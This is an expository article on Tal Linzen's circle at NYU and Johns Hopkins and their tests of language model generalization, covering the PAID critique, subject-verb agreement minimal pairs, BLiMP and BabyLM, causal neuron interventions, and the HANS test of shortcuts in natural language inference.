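# Tal Linzen, his students and the testing of generalization in language models

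## The researchers and their argument for testing generalization

Tal Linzen is a linguist at New York University (NYU) who studies how people and computer models learn language. He argues that a high score on text resembling a model's training data is weak evidence that the model has learned language as a person does, and that researchers should also test models on sentences chosen to differ from the training data in particular ways. Linzen has written such tests with students and collaborators since 2016. Several have been taken up by others in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language.

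### The people

Linzen received his doctorate from NYU in 2015, was a postdoctoral researcher at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, taught at Johns Hopkins University and returned to NYU in 2020, according to the profile *Tal Linzen* from the NYU Center for Data Science. He is now an associate professor of linguistics and data science at NYU and a research scientist at Google, so he works in the industry whose habits he criticizes. He writes on his website that in both jobs he also works on evaluating large language models and on their post-training, the later stages of training that turn a word predictor into a usable product.

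The Computation and Psycholinguistics Lab, which Linzen directs, lists Tom McCoy, Grusha Prasad, Aaron Mueller, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster as alumni. Of these, only McCoy, Prasad and Mueller were his doctoral students, all at Johns Hopkins.

Linzen and the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky jointly advised McCoy, who is now an assistant professor of linguistics at Yale, according to the speaker profile *Tom McCoy* on Underline. His best-known paper with Linzen introduced HANS, a test for shortcuts in reasoning about sentences. Prasad studied under Linzen from 2017 to 2022 and then became an assistant professor of computer science at Colgate University, according to *Grusha Prasad CV* (2026). Their joint work applies experimental methods from the study of human reading to models. Mueller wrote a computer science dissertation under Linzen and Mark Dredze, worked with Linzen on grammar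 tests in several languages, and is now an assistant professor at Boston University, according to the university's page *Aaron Mueller, PhD*.

Kim also earned a doctorate at Johns Hopkins, but with Smolensky and Kyle Rawlins as advisers, according to *Najoung Kim CV* (2024). Linzen sat on the dissertation committee, shared a research grant with Kim and co-wrote COGS, a test of how models interpret new combinations of familiar words. Kim is now an assistant professor of linguistics at Boston University (*Najoung Kim*, Boston University). Schuster completed a doctorate at Stanford and then worked under Linzen as a postdoctoral researcher at NYU. The two studied whether models keep track of the people and things a text has introduced. Schuster has been an assistant professor in Vienna since April 2025, according to the University of Vienna's *Herzlich Willkommen Sebastian Schuster!* Linzen's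 online publication list includes joint papers with all five.

### The terms

A language model is a system trained to predict words in text. Linzen's 2019 article *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* uses the example *the cat is on the mat*. After *cat*, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that *is*, the actual next word, will get a higher probability in similar contexts. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives a probability for a whole sentence.

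Fine-tuning means training such a model further on examples of one task. In natural language inference (NLI), for example, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the examples are pairs of sentences labeled with the right answers.

Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 of these pairs, fine-tunes a model on 9,000 picked at random and tests it on the other 1,000. This is an in-distribution test, because the same process produced the training and test items. If the researcher instead tests the model on newly written pairs in which both sentences contain the same words in a different order, and the training data had few pairs like that, the test is out-of-distribution.

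An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the same data. Linzen illustrates this with English questions. A learner who hears *My walrus can giggle* and *Can my walrus giggle?* might conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front, or that the auxiliary of the main clause does. Both rules fit this example, but they give different results for *My walrus that will eat can giggle*, where moving the first auxiliary yields the nonsensical *Will my walrus that eat can giggle?* If a learner has never encountered a sentence of this kind and still forms the question correctly, something other than the examples must have favored the correct rule.

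### The 2020 argument

*How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) criticized how NLP then measured progress. Researchers typically pretrained a model on as much text as they could get, fine-tuned it on a benchmark's training items and reported its accuracy on the benchmark's test items. Public leaderboards such as GLUE and SuperGLUE ranked models by their average accuracy across several tasks. Linzen called this approach "Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed" (PAID) evaluation, after the two features he objected to.

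"Pretraining-agnostic" means that the rankings did not account for how much text a model had trained on. Developers often reported this amount only in gigabytes, so Linzen converted it to words, assuming 4.7 letters per English word plus a space. BERT, a Google model from October 2018, trained on 3.3 billion words. XLNet and RoBERTa, from the summer of 2019, trained on about 13 billion and 28 billion, and T5, from October 2019, on about 130 billion, roughly forty times as many as BERT a year earlier. T5 scored 88.9% on SuperGLUE, more than 20 points above BERT and just under the 89.8% scored by untrained human annotators, yet the two models differed mainly in scale.

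Linzen estimated that a person encounters fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. He drew on recordings from the home of one MIT professor, whose child heard or spoke about eight million words between the ages of 9 and 24 months. Children in poorer Western families hear about three million a year, and Tsimane parents in Bolivia spend about a fifteenth as much time talking to their children as highly educated American parents do. A ranking of T5 above BERT combined the effects of the model's design, the size of its corpus and its makers' budget. A model that learned a great deal from thirty million words would have finished near the bottom and gone unnoticed. Linzen also raised the possibility that the winning designs work only with far more data than a person gets, in which case the field was searching among the wrong designs.

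"Identically distributed" refers to in-distribution testing, and Linzen's main evidence on this point came from NLI. To build a large data set cheaply, researchers paid crowdworkers to read a sentence and write another that contradicted it. Many simply inserted *not*. They had much less reason to use *not* when asked to write a sentence that followed from the original, so the word became a strong sign of contradiction in the data. Models learned this and answered "contradiction" to most pairs whose second sentence contained a negation. The rule does not hold in general, since *the man is awake* entails *the man is not sleeping*. But a random split puts the same quirk into both the training and test items, so a model that relies on it scores well.

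After fine-tuning on one such data set, BERT did well on the matching test items but was likely to judge that *the detective followed the suspect* entails *the suspect followed the detective*, a mistake few people would make. Linzen added in a footnote that comparisons with human annotators were unfair because the models had been trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of the data set's patterns, while the annotators had only their general knowledge of the language.

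Linzen concluded that a high score under this recipe didn't show human-like generalization, and that working to raise such scores might not bring models anywhere near it. He did not argue that the models couldn't use grammar, and he cited work in which BERT relied on word order much more after researchers added training examples that made its importance clear.

### What he proposed

Linzen wanted to keep leaderboards because competing on a shared score lets one group build a benchmark, another design models and a third supply the engineering. But he worried that the researchers documenting models' failures had no influence on those building the models, and he proposed a second leaderboard, the "Generalization Leaderboard", to bring the two groups together.

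Under the proposal, every model would train on the same moderate-sized corpus, with separate rankings for smaller and smaller portions of it, some below 100 million words. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, later put this idea into practice. Researchers would build matching corpora and tests in several languages and train a separate model on each, because children don't learn English first and then transfer it to another language. No one would fine-tune a model on the benchmark itself. The model would learn the task from a separate data set, preferably from a handful of examples. Papers would report accuracy for each grammatical phenomenon as well as the average. GLUE had offered such a breakdown, including diagnostic examples by experts, but hardly anyone paid attention to it.

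Linzen's remaining proposal, which he called normative evaluation, is the most closely related to the tests his circle went on to build. In it, experts write controlled examples that define how a system *ought* to perform the task, and they make the examples hard to solve with rules of thumb that ignore linguistic structure.

This differs from adversarial evaluation, though the two are easy to confuse. An adversarial tester starts with a particular trained model and an item it gets right, then alters the item in ways that shouldn't affect the answer until the model's answer changes. Robin Jia and Percy Liang did this in 2017 by adding irrelevant sentences to the paragraphs that question-answering systems had to read. Because the tester keeps the alterations that work, the failures prove that a weakness exists but are a poor guide to how often it matters. A normative tester doesn't target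 a particular model and would be content to see every model pass.

The distinction between adversarial and normative tests is less clear in practice, since experts choose their examples partly by guessing what models get wrong. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) describe HANS as "adversarially constructed", although its sentences have fixed right answers that don't depend on any model's mistakes. By Linzen's definition, it is closer to a normative test.

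Other researchers shared Linzen's concerns and methods. The idea of controlled sentences came from psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people process language. In 2019, Linzen described adapting materials that psychologists had designed to test people's sensitivity to sentence structure. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had published SCAN in 2018, which tests whether a network can carry out new combinations of simple commands it already knows. Also in 2018, two other teams, led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak, had documented the accidental patterns in NLI data. ACL 2020 (2020) announced that the Association for Computational Linguistics had given Linzen's paper an honorable mention and its top prize to CheckList, another method for testing models' behavior beyond average accuracy.

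### Objections

People learn language while seeing, touching and doing things, so comparing word counts alone may be meaningless. Linzen replied that it was unclear whether any plausible amount of other experience could make up for the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion. He proposed testing this by training models on images as well as text. His reply is reason enough not to dismiss the comparison, but it relies on the size of the gap, and he had no measurement of how much a child's other experience contributes to learning language.

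The gap has since grown. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) compare the 100 million words, at most, that a child encounters by the age of 12 with the 15 trillion used to train Meta's Llama 3. They also concede more to the objection than Linzen did in 2020. Most people know that bananas are yellow from seeing them, they note, and a model may need something equivalent to predict words exactly as people do. But they report that the BabyLM models have learned robust generalizations from 100 million words or less, which weakens Linzen's earlier suspicion that the winning designs might work only with vast amounts of data.

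Linzen grants that an engineer might not care whether a model learns as a person does. A ranking that ignores corpus size is useful to someone who wants to use a finished model in a product, and Oh and Linzen call superhuman prediction harmless or even desirable in many applications. I think this concession covers only half the argument, though.

The concession applies to the complaint about word counts but not to the one about in-distribution tests. A product's users will send it sentences unlike the training items, and a model that predicts contradiction whenever *not* appears will make errors on them too.

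The most serious challenge to this argument is that people now use models differently. Few people still fine-tune a model for each task. Most write an instruction in a prompt, perhaps with some worked examples, and the model does the task with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The benchmark then has no training set for its test set to resemble. In a way these are the models Linzen asked for, since they need minimal instruction, but they were trained on the huge corpora he distrusted.

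But the material that resembles the test now appears earlier in training. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material for each task, the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both.

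Memorized test questions probably don't explain this. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead when the researchers scored them by the probability they assigned to each answer, but they did lead when the same questions were rewritten as multiple choice. The newer models seem to have been trained on the format. The proposed fix, fine-tuning every model before the test, doesn't really contradict Linzen's rule against fine-tuning on the benchmark, because the training questions for MMLU came from other benchmarks and Linzen allowed fine-tuning on a separate data set.

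It has become much harder to say which tests are out-of-distribution at all. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, counted a model as contaminated if it had trained on the same kind of data as the test, even without seeing the test items, but its evaluators knew almost nothing about some models' training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes. Small-scale experiments are one way around the problem. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that they expected to contain no typing errors. They then added errors to the test stories and could be fairly sure these were new to the model.

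So the literal description of PAID is out of date, but the reasoning behind it holds. A score supports a claim about generalization only if someone can say how the test differs from the model's training data. Normative tests are partly useful even when nobody can say this, since a model that fails one has failed at something the experts consider part of the task, whatever it trained on. A pass is harder to interpret, because the training data may have included many similar items.

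A model that passes one test of generalization may not pass another. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on one NLI data set at a time and tested them on seven others. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model reached 86.0% on one of the others and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. With performance on the original task held constant, doing better on one out-of-distribution test went with doing better on a second in some models and worse in others. These models are fairly small by current standards, and the researchers could not rule out that some had seen the tests in pretraining. Still, the result supports Linzen's proposal to report each phenomenon separately.

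## Testing grammar with minimal pairs

Linzen's practice of testing one phenomenon at a time began with subject-verb agreement in English. A present-tense verb must match its subject in number, as in *the key is* but *the keys are*. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used this rule in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* to test whether a neural network learns the structure of sentences from ordinary text.

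### Why agreement makes a good test

In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the verb agrees with *keys*, although *cabinet* is closer to it. A network that had only learned to match the verb to the nearest noun would choose *is*. Psycholinguists use the term "attractor" for a noun like *cabinet* that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. When a sentence has no attractor, matching the nearest noun and matching the subject usually give the same verb, so a correct answer doesn't show which rule the network learned. An attractor just before the verb separates the two rules, because matching the nearest noun then always gives the wrong verb.

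The networks were LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a memory of the earlier words. Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and trained one LSTM specifically to guess, from the words before a verb, whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in only 0.83% of the test sentences. But a network that received only the common nouns of each sentence was wrong in just 4.2%, because most sentences are short and simple. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. With four attractors, it was 17.6%.

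Language models did much worse. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Google's largest public language model at the time, trained on a billion words, chose the wrong verb in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone was not enough to teach a network this kind of grammar.

That conclusion has not held up. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained only to predict words, later got 89.0% of the agreement items on a benchmark right, compared with 90.9% for individual people.

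### Building the sentences

Hard sentences are rare in a corpus, and those that occur often contain clues other than grammar. In *People from the capital often eat pizza*, a network could choose *eat* over *eats* because capitals don't eat. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, therefore used templates to generate about 350,000 minimal pairs, each consisting of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in one respect. Testing one linguistic ability at a time with sentences built for the purpose became known as targeted evaluation.

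Besides agreement, the pairs covered reflexive pronouns such as *himself* and words such as *ever*, which normally need a negation. *No students have ever lived here* is grammatical and *Most students have ever lived here* is not. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Suppose a model gives the words *The farmer near the parents* a probability of one in a trillion. It then gives *smiles* 0.0004 and *smile* 0.0006, and the end of the sentence 0.1 after either verb. Multiplying these yields 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the grammatical sentence, with *smiles*, and 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the ungrammatical one, with *smile*, so the model scores 0 on this pair. The size of the difference doesn't affect the score. If the model scores 1 on each of the other three combinations of singular and plural nouns, its average over the four pairs is 75%, where guessing would give 50%.

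Marvin and Linzen tested three models trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia: a simple model that looks at sequences of up to five words, an LSTM, and an LSTM that also learned to label each word with its grammatical role. They gave the same choices to people recruited online. Some of the accuracies, in percent, were as follows (the correct form comes first in each example):

| Construction | Example | LSTM | LSTM with grammar labels | People |
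|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author laughs/laugh | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles/smile | 57 | 69 | 85 |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims/swim | 50 | 57 | 85 |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love/loves swims | 84 | 89 | 78 |
| Reflexive across a relative clause | The manager that the architects like doubted himself/themselves | 55 | 56 | 87 |
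| Simple *ever* | No/Most students have ever lived here | 40 | 48 | 98 |

On sentences like *The authors that the minister likes laugh*, the plain LSTM was right only 18% of the time, far below chance, because it tended to match the verb to *minister* instead of *authors*. People make such mistakes too, though they got 77% of these sentences right. Marvin and Linzen did not treat human accuracy as a ceiling for the models.

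Some results had little to do with syntax. In simple agreement, the LSTM was right every time with *is* and *are* but only 60% of the time with *swims*. The five-word model got just 6% of the simple items with *ever* right, probably because *most students* is more common than *no students*. Marvin and Linzen acknowledged that these pairs tested word frequency along with grammar.

They had also hoped to show that targeted tests reveal something that average word prediction misses, but their three models ranked the same on both measures. A 2018 study by Ke Tran and colleagues, which they cite, provided better evidence. It found that a model without an LSTM's running memory predicted text slightly better than an LSTM overall but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement.

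### From English agreement to shared benchmarks

In *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, Mueller, Nicolai, Linzen and two colleagues (2020) extended the agreement tests to French, German, Hebrew and Russian, using templates written by native or fluent speakers. They trained an LSTM on about 80 million words of Wikipedia in each of these languages and in English. Average accuracy ranged from 77% in English to 90% in German. Models tended to do better in languages whose words carry more grammatical endings, perhaps because the endings make structure easier to detect. Accuracy on agreement across an object relative clause was close to chance in every language except German, where it was 81%.

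The model trained on all five languages did worse on average than the single-language models in every language, though it might have been expected to apply what it learned in one language to the others. Multilingual BERT did well in English and poorly in Hebrew and Russian, so a model's English score did not reliably predict how well it handled grammar in another language.

The best-known set of minimal pairs, *BLiMP* (2019), came from outside Linzen's circle. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, who were all at New York University before Linzen returned there, credited the earlier agreement studies but wanted much wider coverage. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar. Its vocabulary has over 3,000 words, while Marvin and Linzen had used fewer than 200. GPT-2 scored 81.5% overall, against 88.6% for individual people. It was weaker on "islands", parts of a sentence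 from which a question word cannot move, where it scored 70.6%. An LSTM scored 46.6% on islands, slightly below chance.

BLiMP soon became a standard test, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* included it. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) objected that its templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that an odd sentence such as *Sam ran around some glaciers* still allows a fair comparison, because its ungrammatical partner is equally odd. That argument does not address the lack of variety, which matters because a thousand sentences from one template are much weaker evidence of a general ability than a thousand sentences with different structures would be.

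*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), another project without Linzen or the five researchers introduced earlier, has 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. It achieves this breadth by testing only agreement, and Indo-European languages dominate it. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) takes the method beyond grammar. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to each point on a rating scale, for tasks such as recognizing figurative language.

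### BabyLM

The BabyLM Challenge uses BLiMP to compare models trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. It began in 2023, and its two main tracks allow 10 million and 100 million words of training text, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Linzen and Mueller helped write the report on the 2024 contest. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) lists both on the 2026 organizing committee, along with Alex Warstadt, who worked on BLiMP. The contest has also used a test by Kim and Schuster.

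The 2025 contest ranked systems separately for language tasks and for resemblance to people. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that a system by Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track. The system learned by filling in hidden words, and its training method changed which words to hide along the way. The main contest had used only English, but the 2026 edition is multilingual. A separate *First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) has also taken place.

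The word limits make these models more comparable to children than ordinary language models are, but differences remain. Contestants may use as much computation as they like and go through the text ten times, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words, most of them repeats. In the first contest, only 39% of the text was of a kind that children hear, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. Success in BabyLM is therefore good evidence that a network can learn a grammatical contrast from limited text, but weaker evidence that a child could learn it the same way.

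### Looking inside the models

A model's score on a pair shows which sentence it gives the higher probability, but not how it computes the probabilities. So researchers began to use matched sentences in experiments on the network itself.

Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations in Neural Language Models*, borrowed a method from psycholinguistics. People process a sentence structure more easily when they have just read another sentence with that structure, an effect called priming. To imitate this, the researchers fine-tuned an LSTM on sentences with one structure and then measured its surprisal on other sentences. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so it is high for unexpected words. If fine-tuning on one kind of relative clause lowers surprisal on another, the network presumably represents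 the two in similar ways. The LSTM showed such effects for several kinds of relative clause.

*Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* (2020) disputed this interpretation by reproducing the positive results with models that had no access to syntax, including one trained on scrambled sentences. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) used tighter controls, limiting the overlap in words and meaning between the practice and test sentences, and most of its models still showed some priming for most constructions. Priming therefore probably detects something about structure, but the 2019 experiment alone could not establish that.

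A more direct approach is to change something inside the network and see whether its output changes. Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, a team that also included Linzen, did this with single neurons. A neuron is one of the many numbers a network computes between its input and its output. One such intervention goes as follows, again with invented probabilities:

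1. Give the model *The mother behind the cars* and divide the probability of the wrong verb, *approve*, by that of the right one, *approves*. Suppose the ratio is 0.05.
2. Give it *The mothers behind the cars* and record the value of one neuron.
3. Return to the original sentence, but set that neuron to the recorded value and let the rest of the network run as usual.
4. Calculate the ratio again. If it is now 0.08, the neuron's effect is 0.08/0.05 − 1, or 0.6.

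A large effect means that the neuron helps carry the subject's number to the verb. Finlayson and colleagues averaged these effects over many sentences and compared the network's layers, the stages through which it processes its input. In GPT-2, when the verb directly followed the subject, the effects of the most influential neurons grew toward the last layers. When anything came between subject and verb, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper middle of the network. The researchers took this as a sign that the network uses one mechanism when subject and verb are adjacent and another when they are separated. A network with random weights showed almost no effect, so the pattern came from training.

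They also measured the margin between the right and wrong verbs, which accuracy scores leave out. Larger versions of GPT-2 did not consistently have larger margins, even though larger models tend to choose the right verb more often. GPT-2 favored the correct verb more strongly after plural subjects in every structure, possibly because the plural verb is its default. The team changed only one neuron at a time, so the experiment could not show how neurons work together.

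In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks, Mueller and others later made similar interventions on "features", patterns of activity that can extend over many neurons. They again used agreement as one of their test cases. Most recently, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared three constructions across fifteen languages, and *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared languages with visible verb agreement to languages without it.

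### Objections to scoring by probability

Test designers usually choose a small number of verbs. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that this misrepresents what models can do, and proposed two scores that use many more verbs. The first counts every verb equally, and it showed that models still had trouble with verbs that were unlikely in the sentence. Models did well on the second, which estimates how often a model's own writing would be correct by giving more weight to the verbs it is likely to produce.

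The two results are compatible with each other and with Marvin and Linzen's finding about *is* and *swims*. Someone who wants a model to write grammatical text needs the second score. The first is more relevant to Linzen's question about whether models generalize as people do, since a person who knows the agreement rule can apply it to a rare verb.

Sentence length and word frequency cause a different problem. Each additional word lowers a sentence's probability, and rare words lower it more than common ones, but people's judgments of grammar depend much less on either. In a well-made pair these effects largely cancel. They do not cancel when researchers compare a model's probabilities with people's ratings of single sentences, so a common correction, called SLOR, adjusts for both:

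$$\text{SLOR} = \frac{p-u}{\ell}$$

Here $p$ is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the sentence, $u$ is the logarithm of the probability it would have from word frequencies alone, and $\ell$ is its length. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, a team that included Linzen, suspected that one fixed correction would not suit every model. Their version is

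$$\text{MORCELA} = \frac{p-\beta u+\gamma}{\ell}$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to human ratings separately for each model. On 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal, this raised the correlation with people's ratings by up to 0.17 over SLOR. The best value of $\beta$ was below 1 for every model, and it tended to fall as models got larger, because larger models are better at predicting rare words from context. SLOR had therefore been making large models look less like people than they were. The new correction has a practical cost, though, since someone must first collect the ratings to fit it.

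The deepest objection is that probability and grammaticality are different. Noam Chomsky's *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* was very improbable when he devised it in the 1950s, but it is grammatical. Evelina Leivada and colleagues argued in 2024 that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, and that if probability reflected grammar, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

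Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, replied with a derivation. Suppose that every sentence in a corpus begins as a message $m$, which a writer nearly always expresses grammatically but occasionally, with a small probability $\epsilon$, expresses with an error. The probability of a grammatical sentence $s$ then depends almost entirely on how likely anyone is to want to convey its message:

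$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m)$$

Its ungrammatical partner $s'$ is a failed attempt at the same message, so its probability also includes the cost of the error:

$$\log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + \log A$$

The term $A$ covers how many different errors were possible and how likely the messages of similar sentences are, and Hu and colleagues treat it as constant. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the effect of the message and leaves only that of the error, so a comparison within a pair can be informative about grammar. When the sentences compared are not a minimal pair, the message may matter more than the error. For example, GPT-2 gives *The moons emerge* a lower probability than the ungrammatical *The moon emerge*, presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

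Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the two sentences of a pair tended to have high or low probabilities together, and larger gaps in probability went with larger gaps in people's ratings. The theory also predicts that this second relationship weakens as the two sentences differ more in meaning. It did in English, but the Chinese data showed no clear weakening.

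They then pooled the English sentences without regard to pairs. Even with corrections for length and frequency, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. In the usual comparison within pairs, the models were right about 80% of the time. The difference is fairly small given how important pairing is to the theory, though many of the pairs in existing benchmarks don't match closely in meaning.

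The derivation answers the argument about thresholds, since even a model with perfect knowledge of grammar would have no threshold if it also reflected how likely people are to say things. It does not show that a model has learned a rule, because the same mathematics applies to any system that estimates sentence probabilities accurately enough, however it does so. Leivada and colleagues are also right that people can judge a sentence by itself, an ability that a pair score does not measure.

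## Tests that reveal shortcuts

A model can do well on subject-verb agreement and still ignore grammar in other tasks. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) showed this for natural language inference with a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). HANS tests for shortcuts, which the paper calls heuristics. These are rules of thumb that work on most training examples but not in general.

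### How HANS works

The test covers three shortcuts. Each one leads a model to conclude, wrongly, that the second sentence below follows from the first.

| Shortcut | The model says "entailment" when the second sentence... | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
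| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these rules because they usually give the right answer in MNLI, the usual training data, a crowdsourced collection with 392,702 training pairs. When the second sentence of a pair uses only words from the first, it follows from the first in 2,158 pairs and doesn't in 261. A model that relies on word overlap is therefore right about 89% of the time when the rule applies. The counts are more lopsided for subsequences (1,274 against 72) and constituents (1,004 against 58).

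Even the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the shortcut. In 133 of them, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in *I don't care* and *I care*. A model could get these right by keeping that shortcut and adding a second one about negation.

To build HANS, the researchers wrote ten templates for each shortcut, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template produced 1,000 pairs, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model couldn't reject a sentence just because it was absurd. Where a template depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction.

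A model that always answers "entailment" is right on all 15,000 pairs where the shortcuts work and wrong on the other 15,000, so it scores 50% overall. A model that guesses at random also scores about 50% overall, but it gets about half of each group right. Telling the two models apart requires a separate score for each group.

BERT came close to the first pattern. After fine-tuning on MNLI, it scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the half of HANS where the shortcuts work, it scored at least 95% for each one. On the other half, it scored 16% for word overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. The six figures average about 55%, which looks only slightly better than guessing. On subject-object swaps, such as *The senators mentioned the artist* and *The artist mentioned the senators*, BERT's accuracy was 0%. Three older kinds of model did no better overall.

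HANS is also harder than MNLI for people. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of the 200 for failing very simple control questions. An earlier study had found 92% on MNLI for the same population. Three linguists who had never seen HANS averaged 97% on it. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on the two halves of HANS, at 75% and 77%, so the shortcuts probably don't explain their errors.

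### Was the data at fault?

One could object that BERT's failure is the fault of the people who collected MNLI. If almost every training pair with overlapping words is an entailment, then it is reasonable to infer entailment from overlap.

McCoy and colleagues largely agreed. BERT was already known to do well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object, and they thought fine-tuning on a comparatively small data set was unlikely to have erased this ability. They thought it more likely that the examples in MNLI did not make clear that the ability mattered for inference. But they also considered the models partly at fault. One of the older models, which received each sentence with its grammatical structure already marked, did somewhat better on subsequences and constituents than two others trained on the same pairs. MNLI must therefore contain some evidence against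 the shortcuts, which a learner with a suitable inductive bias can use.

They tested the explanation by retraining the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. As expected, a model that ignores word order still got only 26% of the pairs where word overlap misleads right.

This shows that BERT can make the distinctions, but the 100% score is not evidence of general learning, because HANS is an in-distribution test for a model trained on the templates. The researchers therefore repeated the training five times, each time withholding six of the thirty kinds of pair and testing on those.

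BERT got every subject-object swap right without having trained on any, but with passives it seemed to learn a new shortcut, treating them all like the ones it had seen. When the training pairs included only passives that supported the second sentence, BERT got 0% of the other passives right. When they included only passives that didn't support it, BERT got 0% of the supporting ones right, although ordinary MNLI training had given it 100% on these.

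The added pairs also helped on a separate data set about comparisons, with sentences like *the cat is not more nasty than the dog*. On pairs where word overlap misleads, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Better data reduces the problem but does not reliably teach a model the general rule, and someone has to know which shortcut to correct before writing the extra examples.

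### One hundred copies of BERT

The first HANS results came from a single fine-tuned copy of BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI to find out how much such results depended on chance. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small final component that chooses a label.

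The copies performed very similarly on MNLI, with accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. Their accuracy varied much more on subject-object swaps, from 0% to 66.2% with an average of 19%, and on another kind of misleading word overlap, from 4% to 76%.

So the 0% on swaps in the original paper was at the bottom of the range, and another laboratory following the same recipe could have reported 60%. The broader conclusion still holds, because no copy scored above 14% on misleading subsequences or above 24% on misleading constituents. But a researcher who trains one copy each of two designs and finds that the second generalizes better may only have been lucky with the second, and MNLI scores would not reveal this. Comparing designs therefore requires several training runs of each.

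McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights fit MNLI about equally well, so small chance differences determine which one a model ends up with. People, by contrast, arrive at similar grammars after hearing quite different sentences as children. The researchers proposed giving models stronger inductive biases or training data with more kinds of sentences.

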